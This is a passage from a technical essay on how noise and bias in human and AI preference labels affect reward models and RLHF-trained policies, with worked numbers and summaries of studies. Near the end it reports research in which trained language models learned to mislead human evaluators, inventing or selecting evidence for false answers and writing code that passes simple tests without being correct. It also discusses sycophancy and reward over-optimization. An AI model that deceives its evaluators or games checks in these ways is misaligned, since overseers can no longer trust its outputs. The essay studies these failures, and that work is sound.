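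In the earlier example, the length coefficient was 0.24 for people and 0.60 for a judge. Suppose A is better than B by 0.4, B is longer, and length should not count. The target preference for A is 60%, but people choose A 54% of the time and the judge chooses it 45% of the time. With unlimited labels, a reward model trained on the human choices would still rank A first, though by too small a margin, while one trained on the judge's choices would rank B first. If 20% of the target labels were flipped at random instead, A would still be preferred in 56% of them.

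Bias reverses a ranking only when it outweighs the true difference between two responses, so close pairs are the most vulnerable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies this mechanism in sycophancy. It works out when bias in annotators' choices gives a higher average reward to responses that agree with the user. Such reward gaps were common in the paper's computational experiments.

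Many real errors probably fall between random noise and systematic bias. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance that a label is flipped as a function of the responses' lengths and the score gap between them. The simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treat random flips separately from flips that depend on features of the pair.

Suppose labels flip 10% of the time when the labeler preferred the longer response and 30% of the time when the labeler preferred the shorter one. If two responses are equally good and the labeler prefers each half the time, the longer one gets $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 60\%$ of the labels. The average flip rate is 20%, the same as before, but the errors now bias the labels toward longer responses.

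### How many human labels match a biased judge

Suppose a team wants to estimate how often people prefer one response to another, and the true rate is 60%. With $n$ independent and unbiased human labels, the expected squared error is $0.6 \times 0.4 / n = 0.24/n$. An AI judge whose rate is off by $b$ has a squared error of $b^2$, no matter how many times the team queries it. The two errors are equal when $n = 0.24/b^2$.

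| Judge's bias | Squared error that remains | Human labels needed to match unlimited AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.01 | 24 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 96 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 600 |
| 1 point | 0.0001 | 2,400 |

Halving the judge's bias quadruples the number of human labels needed to match the judge, so a moderate improvement in judges can change which source is better.

These numbers assume that human labels have no bias. If human labels are biased by 3 points, it takes 150 of them to match a judge that is biased by 5. If they are biased by 5 points or more, no number of them will match that judge. A bias that large could easily occur on questions of fact, given how many errors crowdworkers missed in confident answers.

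Training a reward model takes far more labels than measuring preference on a single pair, because the model has to learn about many kinds of prompts and responses. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that it takes 28 to 97 labels to estimate the preference rate for one pair to within 10 points, if that rate is between 30% and 70%. The lower figure gives 75% confidence and the higher one 95%. At 97 labels per pair, Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs would need 15.6 million labels.

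One label per pair, which is the usual number, can still be enough because what a reward model learns from one pair also applies to others. As a rough guide from ordinary regression, estimating 1,000 independent quantities takes about 1,000 times as many labels as estimating one, or 96,000 instead of 96. Nobody knows how many independent quantities a reward model has to learn, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

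The judge's bias also varies from one kind of prompt to another, so its average bias can badly understate the problem. A judge that is off by 15 points on a tenth of prompts and unbiased on the rest has an average bias of only 1.5 points. Its average squared error is 0.00225, almost as large as the 0.0025 of a judge that is off by 5 points everywhere.

More data has limited value even without a biased judge. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on growing samples of four public datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF benefited most from size, with accuracy on its own test pairs rising by an average of 2.4% to 4.7% each time the sample doubled. On RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models score the better response higher, adding data often had no effect or lowered scores. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF worked better than 140,000 from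 Anthropic's dataset. Anthropic's labels probably measured something slightly different from what the benchmark tests, and a bigger sample cannot remove that difference.

### Bias as correlated error

Bias is error that labels share, so we can also describe it as a correlation. Suppose each label's error has a part that all labels share, with variance $\tau^2$, and an independent part with variance $\sigma^2$. The errors of any two labels then have a correlation of $\rho = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. By the formula for averaging several judges, $n$ labels are worth $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. This value can never exceed $1/\rho$, so with a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 labels and a million labels are both worth about 20 independent ones.

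The judge that is off by 5 points gives the same result as before. The shared part of its squared error is 0.0025, out of a total label variance of 0.24, so the correlation is about 0.01 and the limit is 96 labels. A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice in the labels, but it means that labels after the first few hundred add almost nothing to this estimate.

The formula also applies to people. If all the annotators in a pool prefer long answers, their errors are correlated, just like those of a single judge. A habit particular to one person does less damage, because it correlates only that person's labels. Suppose 20 people give 50 labels each, with an error correlation of 0.05 within each person's labels and none between people. Their 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 290 independent ones. If all 1,000 had come from one judge with the same correlation, they would be equivalent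 to about 20.

This advantage of human labels depends on annotators having different habits. Those habits become more alike when annotators share instructions and training, or when a contractor dismisses people for disagreeing with their colleagues.

Working conditions might also create shared errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged stress or distressing material could change what annotators reward. These changes average out if they are independent and vary around each person's usual judgement, but they remain in the data if the same conditions affect a whole workforce for months. Checks based on agreement would not detect these shared changes.

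Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis, without data to test it. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what an annotator read beforehand. A company that keeps such records could test the idea by having annotators judge the same pairs early and late in their shifts.

### Accuracy under random flips

Several teams have corrupted labels on purpose to see how much corruption a reward model can tolerate. In an early test, Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random in four datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped.

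With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, but if the peak were 70%, random guessing would keep 71% of it. The lowest result, 78.9%, came from a Llama 2 model trained on Anthropic's data. With a peak of 70%, that model would have been right only 55% of the time. Most of the other results were above 90%, so the general finding holds, but not for every model and dataset.

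The models' predicted probabilities also moved toward 50%, as the flip formula implies. The shift was faster on Anthropic's and Chatbot Arena's data, and Shen and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's labels were already noisier. If each of Anthropic's labelers was right 75.5% of the time, as the simple model of their agreement implied, flipping 30% of the labels would raise the error rate from 24.5% to about 40%.

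*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and HelpSteer2's seven-point preference scale. It replaced some labels with a random point on the scale. A random point favors the other response three times out of seven, so replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of preferences. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, a second benchmark for reward models.

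| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

In the last row, the labels contain no information, because equal numbers of preferences are right and wrong and the rest are ties. Accuracy fell gradually before that point, but the losses on RewardBench were still larger than one might expect from Shen and colleagues' account. HelpSteer2 has fewer than 9,000 training pairs, which leaves much less room for errors to average out. The experiment also used only one random seed, so single results vary by chance. For example, the reasoning score on RewardBench was 61.9% with half of the labels replaced but 72.4% with three quarters replaced.

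Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, which moves each label one step up or down the scale with equal probability. They found almost no effect, even when they changed every label. But the errors favored neither response on average, and one step rarely changes which response a label favors. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about bias in the sense used here. A test of bias would have to move every label toward, for example, the longer response.

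### When accuracy holds but margins fall

Wu also trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's data after swapping up to half of the labels at random. Wu tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The accuracy figures below are for the smaller model.

| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost, in points | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.16 |
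| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell slowly, but the average score gap between the two responses shrank faster. For the smaller model, the gap had halved by the time 16.3% of labels were swapped, and for the larger one, by 32.6%. Accuracy measures only which response scores higher, and random flips mostly leave that unchanged, so a team that checks only accuracy could miss a large loss of signal.

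The accuracy losses are also larger than they look. A loss of 17.4 points reduced the model to chance accuracy, so a loss of 4.5 points is about a quarter of its original advantage over chance. Errors in the test labels also make the measured loss smaller than the real one, because the flip formula applies to measured accuracy too. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the original labels are wrong, while the simple model of agreement put the figure near 25%. Depending on which is right, a measured loss of 4.5 points corresponds to a real loss of roughly 6 to 9 points.

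Randomly swapping preference labels reduced the model's high-confidence correct predictions from 39% of test pairs to almost none when half the labels were swapped, but it did not make high-confidence mistakes more common. With a strong bias in the labels, the model would instead learn to make confident mistakes on pairs with the favored feature.

The choice of which labels to swap also mattered. When Wu swapped a random 30% of labels, the model reversed about 20% of its original rankings. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps reversed 23%, but swapping those on the 30% with the smallest gaps reversed 40%. This is surprising, because a wrong label gets the most weight in the loss when it contradicts a large gap. Wu argues that close pairs contribute more to what the model learns, but does not test this explanation. If the result holds up, it counts against human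 labels, since people are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs.

### When noise turns into bias

The growing correlation with length is harder to explain. Wu chose the swaps without regard to length. With unlimited data, the swaps should shrink the effect of every feature on close pairs by the same factor, so length would not gain influence relative to quality.

A reward model can learn the effect of length easily, but it needs many examples to learn whether an argument is sound. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, each label carries about a sixth as much information, so a limited dataset may be enough for the model to learn the effect of length but not the effect of sound reasoning. Random errors in the labels would then produce a systematic error in the reward model.

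With 50% of the labels swapped, the labels contained no information, but the reward model still tended to score longer responses higher. The ordinary correlation between score and length fell to 0.15, while the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the responses, was 0.39. The labels could not have taught the model this tendency, so it probably came from the pretrained model or the training procedure.

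Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found similarly weak evidence in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed every pair with bold text from a dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. The model still scored the bold version higher in 57.5% of test pairs that differed only in bolding. The test had only 200 pairs, so part of the excess over 50% could be chance.

Some of the rise could come from how Wu measured the correlation. Wu calculated it across all test responses, including responses to different prompts, which a reward model never has to compare. As flips shrink the score gaps within pairs, differences between prompts make up more of the total variation, and those differences may be related to length. Measuring how often the longer response in each pair gets the higher score would settle the question.

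If the finding holds up in that test, noise and bias in labels don't correspond exactly to noise and bias in a reward model. Labels with large random errors could produce a biased reward model even if the people who gave them had no bias. More labels, or less noisy ones, would then reduce the model's bias as well as its noise, which would be a reason not to treat human noise as harmless.

### How reward models enlarge small biases

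Systematic label errors harm a reward model much more than random ones. *From Lists to Emojis* started with a dataset without lists and added pairs in which the same response appeared with and without a list, always labeling the list version as better. Without these pairs, the reward model preferred lists in 51% of test pairs. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the dataset raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before filtering, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

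This is close to a worst case because the added pairs differed only in format, so only format could explain their labels, and the remaining data had no examples with lists to contradict them. Real datasets contain both good and bad responses with lists. Still, a few hundred labels that all erred in the same direction clearly changed the model's choices, while Wu's model lost less than one point of accuracy when 16,000 labels were wrong at random.

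Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for the same effect in ordinary training data. They studied five features: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 responses to add it, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the team compared the majority verdict with those of four reward models trained on Skywork, a large collection of preference data.

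The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. The models tended to favor the features (a correlation of +0.36 with their choices), while people slightly disfavored them (−0.12).

The team then examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one response contained jargon, the labels favored it 54.4% of the time. When only one contained a list, they favored it 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that the reward models turned slight patterns in the labels into strong preferences.

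A reward model can exaggerate a slight bias even if it learns the labels perfectly. A 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.18. A model that learned this advantage would score every response with jargon 0.18 higher than the same response without it. Because its scores don't vary the way people's choices do, it would rank the jargon version first in every such pair, although the labels favored jargon only slightly.

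The share of pairs that a reward model gets "wrong" is a poor measure of how strongly it favors a feature. If a feature adds 0.18 to a response's reward, it decides a comparison between near-identical responses but seldom changes the result when one response is much better. The added reward matters most when developers use the model to choose among many similar responses.

The evidence that reward models enlarge a bias in their training labels is weaker for lists than for jargon. The training labels favored the version with a list 65.5% of the time, and the reward models favored it 89.5% of the time. But in the controlled pairs, where little else differed, people preferred lists about as often as the models did, so the lower figure in the training labels probably reflects other differences between the responses. For jargon, people's preferences clearly differed from the models'.

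On the same pairs, three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models in the study chose it less often than people did. A reward model trained on the AI judges' labels would probably choose it more often than those reward models did.

To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on the edited pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length.

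For lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had not favored either feature more than people did, so training against these features moved the models further from human preferences. With only 100 pairs per feature, changes of 4 or 5 points could also be due to chance.

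## What reaches the trained policy

A reward model's mistakes matter more once policy training begins, because the policy moves toward the responses that score highest, including those whose scores are too high.

### How training multiplies errors

The best policy under the penalized objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the odds are therefore

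$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}.$$

Random label flips shrink the gap between two rewards, which has the same effect as a larger $\beta$. If 20% of labels flip, the gap between two responses with similar rewards shrinks to about 60% of its size. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy then changes only as much as it would with clean labels and $\beta = 0.17$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.06 corrects for this only roughly, because flips shrink large gaps more than small ones.

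Changing $\beta$ cannot correct a bias that reverses a ranking. Suppose response A is worse than B by 0.2, but the labels add 0.3 to its reward because it is longer. With $\beta = 0.1$, correct rewards would multiply the odds of A over B by $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, while the biased rewards multiply them by $e^{1} \approx 2.7$. If the reference model produced A and B equally often, the policy would choose A 73% of the time instead of 12%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.06 raises the factor from 2.7 to 5.3. Raising $\beta$ brings the factor closer to 1 but never below it, and also weakens the effect of correct rewards.

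Noise can do more than shrink the gaps, because a reward model trained on too few labels also makes chance errors. Suppose the true rewards of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, and the reward model adds independent normal errors with standard deviation $s$. Multiplying the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ raises the average true reward by $\tau^2/\beta$ and the average error by $s^2/\beta$. The false share of the apparent improvement is

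$$\frac{s^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

If $\tau$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 0.15, a fifth of the improvement is false. Quadrupling the number of labels would typically halve $s$ and cut the false share to about 6%.

In this calculation the policy still improves, but by less than the reward model indicates. A real policy can get worse, because strong pressure to raise its score pushes it toward responses unlike the reward model's training data. Researchers call it over-optimization when the reward keeps rising while the responses get worse.

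### Over-optimization with human and simulated labels

Most of the controlled experiments on policies date from 2023 and 2024. They used small policies and judges that newer models have since surpassed, so their exact numbers are out of date, but some of the mechanisms they found should still apply.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built a cheap simulator of human labeling and compared it with labeling by people. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 example responses, then collected three sets of labels on its answers to another 10,000 instructions. One set came from crowdworkers and another from GPT-4 with a single prompt. The third came from 13 simulated annotators, built from different models and prompts, and they flipped 25% of those labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.

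They trained policies on each set with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the last step of RLHF. People then compared the policies' responses to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Source of labels | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| No preference training (starting model) | 44% |
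| 13 simulated annotators, with 25% flips | 43% |

Each rate has a standard error of a little under 2 points, so human labels lead GPT-4's by about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The noisy simulated labels failed more clearly. They produced no improvement, even though the simulated annotators agreed with a human majority 65% of the time before the flips, about as often as another person did. Comparing these labels with GPT-4's doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the simulated pool also included other models.

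As training continued, win rates for policies trained on human labels or noisy simulated labels rose for a while and then fell, even as the reward kept rising. The researchers saw no fall with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. But the same kind of annotator that labeled the training data also scored the policies, whether people, simulated annotators or GPT-4. A policy over-optimized for GPT-4's preferences could therefore have kept winning when GPT-4 scored it.

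Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels cause much of the over-optimization by making the reward model worse. In their measurements, one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy simulation and 10% for GPT-4. When they changed one part of the simulator at a time, over-optimization was strongest with both random flips and 13 annotators, but it also seemed to appear with flips alone. Random flips don't favor any kind of response, so this is fairly direct evidence that unbiased noise can harm a policy beyond shrinking its rewards.

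Best-of-$n$ sampling, a simpler method, shows signs of the same problem. The starting model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. With a reward model trained on human labels, increasing $n$ from 16 to 1,024 raised the rewards of the chosen responses, but their win rate with human judges was 51% at 16 and 50.7% at 1,024.

### How many wrong labels a policy can tolerate

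Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong labels affect the trained policy. They trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the large reward model labeled them in pairs. The researchers then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels before training the smaller model with DPO. The large reward model also judged how often the trained policy beat the model it started from.

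When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Policies still beat their starting point when 45% of labels were wrong, but did slightly worse than it when half were wrong. The steep drop above 40% fits the flip formula, in which going from 40% to 45% wrong labels quadruples the number of labels needed for the same accuracy.

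The researchers tried three kinds of error: flips at a fixed rate, flips that became more likely when two responses were close, and random errors in the score of each response. All three did similar damage at the same overall rate. None of them systematically favored a feature such as length, so the experiment provides little evidence about biased labels. The scorer also supplied the correct labels, so the labels' target could not differ from the test's, an advantage that real projects rarely have.

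Gao and colleagues' curve may help explain the simulated annotators in *AlpacaFarm*. If 65% of those annotators' choices matched the human majority, flipping a quarter of them at random would lower the match to 57.5%. The other 42.5% of labels would disagree with that majority, which is in the range where performance fell fastest on the curve. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tasks and training methods.

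Increasing $\beta$ did not protect the policies, and on summarization it sometimes made them worse. This is plausible because, in the policy formula, noise already acts like a larger $\beta$, so raising $\beta$ weakens a signal that is too weak as it is. A larger $\beta$ also limits how far the policy can exploit chance errors, but in these experiments that benefit never clearly outweighed the harm from weakening the signal. Discarding pairs with uncertain labels worked better for some kinds of noise.

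A common adjustment for wrong labels, conservative DPO, has a similar weakness. It trains the policy as if each label had a small, fixed chance of being wrong, which pulls the implied preferences toward 50%. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared it with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI labels. Across three policies and seven test sets, conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons.

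The paper's own method tries to identify wrong labels by comparing how strongly the policy's implied scores agree with each label against the recent average. Training follows the label when the scores strongly agree with it, reverses the label when they strongly contradict it, and discourages any strong preference when agreement is near the average. The method starts as ordinary DPO and phases in these corrections once the policy has learned something. As scored by an AI judge, its average win rate against ordinary DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

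This approach suits scattered mistakes better than bias. If most labels favor longer responses, the policy learns to favor them too. Many of the correct labels will then contradict the policy, and the method may reverse them. Cho and colleagues checked for this self-confirmation and report that the method stayed stable, but the policy still has no independent information about an error that most of its labels share.

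### Human and AI labels compared

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of policies trained on human and AI labels. They took existing human preference datasets for summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, label the same pairs, showing it each pair in both orders. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and one on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model. Three people judged each set of responses.

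| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons with the policy trained on human labels, people preferred the summaries from the policy trained on AI labels 50% of the time and its replies in helpful dialogue 52% of the time. Neither figure differs significantly from a tie. In harmless dialogue, the starting model's replies were harmless 64% of the time. Both trained policies improved on that, and the one trained on AI labels was harmless significantly more often than the one trained on human labels. This measure doesn't count helpfulness, though, so a policy can score well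 by refusing to answer.

More than half of the apparent improvement in summaries came from length. The policies trained on human and AI labels both wrote summaries about a quarter longer than the starting model's. With length held equal, their win rates against that model fell from more than 70% to about 60%, and the two policies stayed as close to each other as before.

Reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices better than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks, including summaries (79.3% versus 74.2%) and helpful dialogue (76.0% versus 67.8%). But this advantage did not show up in the policies. One possible reason is that a reward model trained on human labels also learns its annotators' quirks. That helps it predict more labels from the same annotators, but does not make the new people who judge the policy like its outputs more.

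Using a weaker labeler lowered the policy's win rate surprisingly little. When the researchers replaced PaLM 2 Large with a model the size of the policy, agreement with human labels on summaries fell from 78.0% to 62.7%, but the policy's win rate fell only from 71% to 68%. After the length adjustment, both win rates were 59%. The small model favored one position in 56% of pairs, but averaging over both orders removed much of that bias before training.

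The researchers used an AI judge to help choose the final version of each policy. They shortlisted four high-reward versions, had a language model compare them with the starting model, and read about a dozen examples themselves. This could have shifted the human-labeled policy slightly toward what an AI judge prefers. The experiment is still the strongest evidence here that AI labels can match human ones, because people did the final scoring.

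Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, trained Zephyr 7B with DPO on either GPT-4 Turbo's preferences or human preferences from the same dataset. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of 10, the policy trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels scored 6.99 and the one trained on human labels 6.72, compared with 6.75 for the starting model. The researchers suspected that GPT-4's scores favored the policy trained on a related model's labels, so three in-house annotators compared the two policies' answers without knowing which was which. They preferred the policy trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels 63 times and the one trained on human labels 46 times, with 51 ties.

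A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight if the policies were equally good. There is also a stronger reason to doubt that the labels caused the gap. In another test, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses at random in both datasets:

| Labels flipped | GPT-4 Turbo labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.994 | 6.722 |
| 25% | 7.013 | 6.731 |
| 50% | 7.081 | 6.703 |
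| 75% | 6.984 | 6.584 |

With half the labels flipped, neither dataset contains any information about which response is better. The two sources should then have given the same result if they covered the same pairs, but the gap was larger than with the original labels. Even flipping 75% of GPT-4 Turbo's labels hardly changed their score. Chance, differences in the pairs or some other side effect of the training must explain much of the gap.

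The choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the source of the labels. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.00625 for the human labels raised the score to 7.18, above any score the researchers obtained with GPT-4 Turbo's labels. This fits the policy formula, which implies a lower $\beta$ for noisy labels. The researchers did not tune $\beta$ for the AI labels, so the better source remains unknown, but a comparison at one fixed $\beta$ can easily put the noisier labels at a disadvantage. With IPO, a related training method, the two sources ranked in the opposite order, and both policies scored well below the starting model.

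### When labels help less than examples

A team with access to a strong model can have it write answers instead of labeling pairs. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many successful uses of AI feedback first trained a model on GPT-3.5's answers, then trained it further on labels from the stronger GPT-4. They compared this two-step method with training only on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts. Training only on the answers matched or beat the two-step method for every base model they tried. When they used GPT-4's answers in the first step too, adding GPT-4's labels improved the results little or not at all.

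The policy formula suggests that this happens because preference training multiplies the probabilities of responses the reference model already produces, so it can't easily promote an excellent response that the model almost never writes. The researchers illustrated this with 100 possible actions, ranked by true reward. A weak student mostly chose actions around the 40th percentile, and a strong teacher chose them around the 80th. Accurate preference labels on the student's own choices, with $\beta = 0.1$, improved the student but left it short of the teacher. A lower $\beta$ would have improved it more, at the risk of exploiting errors in the learned reward.

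GPT-4 scored the policies that learned from GPT-4, and Claude scored those that learned from Claude. The researchers did this to give AI feedback its best chance. But the scorer may favor responses that share its style as well as those that match its preferences, and Li and colleagues found in their leakage experiments that students pick up more of a model's style from its full responses than from its labels. The scoring could therefore have favored imitation even more than AI feedback. No people scored these policies, so it isn't clear that people would have preferred the imitators.

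### Newer comparisons

Work from 2026 uses stronger labelers but does not repeat the design of *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The closest match, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, relabeled one set of human-labeled pairs with an AI judge but trained only reward models on them.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, built synthetic preference pairs around written quality standards. They report that 20,000 of these pairs worked better than 35,000 human-labeled pairs from HelpSteer3 on four tests. Two of the tests, IFEval and IFBench, use instructions that a program can check, so similar preferences in the labeler and judge can't explain those results. But the two datasets also had different prompts and responses, so the result doesn't show that AI judgement is better than human judgement on the same pair.

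The same problem affects the policies that Banerjee and colleagues trained on human and synthetic data. The policies trained on synthetic data improved quickly and then leveled off, and for one of three base models the helpfulness win rate fell at the largest amount of data. One would expect this pattern from biased labels, which stop helping once their shared error dominates, but also from the responses in the synthetic data, since a single model with 8 billion parameters wrote them all. Policies trained on the human-labeled HelpSteer3 data were still improving at the largest size tested.

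### When the scorer shares the labels' bias

Most of these experiments rely on an AI judge to decide which policy is better. If that judge has the same bias as the labels, it will mistake the bias for quality. Earlier examples used a length coefficient of 0.60 for an AI judge and 0.24 for people. Suppose we train one policy on each kind of label, and they improve equally in every respect except length. Measured in units of the standard deviation of the reference model's response lengths, training adds $\lambda/\beta$ to the average length, by the same calculation as for chance errors. A scorer with its own length coefficient $\lambda_{\text{score}}$ then adds

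$$\lambda_{\text{score}} \times \frac{\lambda_{\text{AI}} - \lambda_{\text{human}}}{\beta}$$

to the log-odds in favor of the AI-labeled policy. With $\beta = 0.5$, that policy's responses are longer than the other's by 0.72 units on average. An AI judge with a coefficient of 0.60 would prefer them about 61% of the time, people about 54%, and a scorer who ignored length 50%.

A second AI judge with the same length coefficient would give the same wrong answer. Human scoring reduces the error here only because people have a smaller coefficient, and does not remove it.

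In *AlpacaFarm*, PPO on noisy simulated labels raised the policy's win rate from 37% to 47% when simulated judges scored it. These were the same 13 judges that had given the labels, but without the added label flips. When people did the scoring, the best such policy had a win rate of 43%, about the same as its starting point's 44%.

Switching AI judges can also shrink a method's measured advantage. Cho and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat part of their evaluation for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Their method's win rate against ordinary DPO fell from 61% to 57% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 77% to 61% on the Vicuna questions. The Vicuna set has only 80 questions, so chance may account for some of the difference. The method still beat DPO on both, but by a margin about half as large.

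Many papers check their judge by measuring how often it agrees with people on a small sample. Two members of Banerjee and colleagues' team, for example, judged 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the scoring model agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. That is reassuring about the judge in general, but it doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes favor policies trained on synthetic data, which is what matters for the comparison. To test that, people and the judge would have to score the same outputs from both kinds of policy, using far more than 50 comparisons, to see whether the difference in win rate is the same under human scores as under the judge's.

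| Finding | Who scored the policies | Result with human scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy simulated labels improve a policy (Dubois and colleagues) | The simulated labelers, then people | The improvement disappears |
| GPT-4's labels improve a policy, though less than human labels (Dubois and colleagues) | People | Both parts hold, the second less securely |
| AI and human labels work equally well for summaries and helpful dialogue (Lee and colleagues) | People | Holds |
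| GPT-4 Turbo's labels beat human labels in DPO (Devanathan and colleagues) | GPT-4, then people | Same direction, but could be chance |
| Damage from wrong labels accelerates above 40% (Gao and colleagues) | The reward model that supplied the correct labels | Unknown |
| Imitating a strong model matches learning from its labels (Sharma, Keh and colleagues) | The same strong model | Unknown |
| Reversing suspicious labels improves DPO (Cho and colleagues) | Two AI judges | Unknown |

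### When people share the labels' bias

Human scoring has the same weakness if the scorers make the same mistakes as the people who labeled the training data. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks where they could establish the right answer without relying on the scorers.

Researchers trained a Llama 2 7B policy to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 4,000 words), choose between two answers to a question and argue for its choice. They used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments, made without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. Then 35 paid evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned twice as much if they were correct.

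| | Judgements of arguments | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in how often evaluators accepted the policy's answer | 6.0 points | 9.4 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The policies' accuracy barely improved in either case. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed between the two answers. The trained policies had learned to invent or select supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The last row includes only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, to rule out the possibility that evaluators had simply faced harder questions.

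People found the policies' answers more convincing, which suggests the reward models had picked up a weakness that human evaluators share. They would have had little reason to do so if the policies had only exploited random quirks of the reward models. Hosking and colleagues also found that crowdworkers miss errors in confident answers, but these policies learned to produce such answers without being instructed to.

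The researchers found a similar pattern in programming, where a program counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. Human approval rose by 14.3 points with little gain in correctness, and the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 points. This experiment is weaker evidence about human labels because the training used none, but the simple tests predicted the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as another evaluator did.

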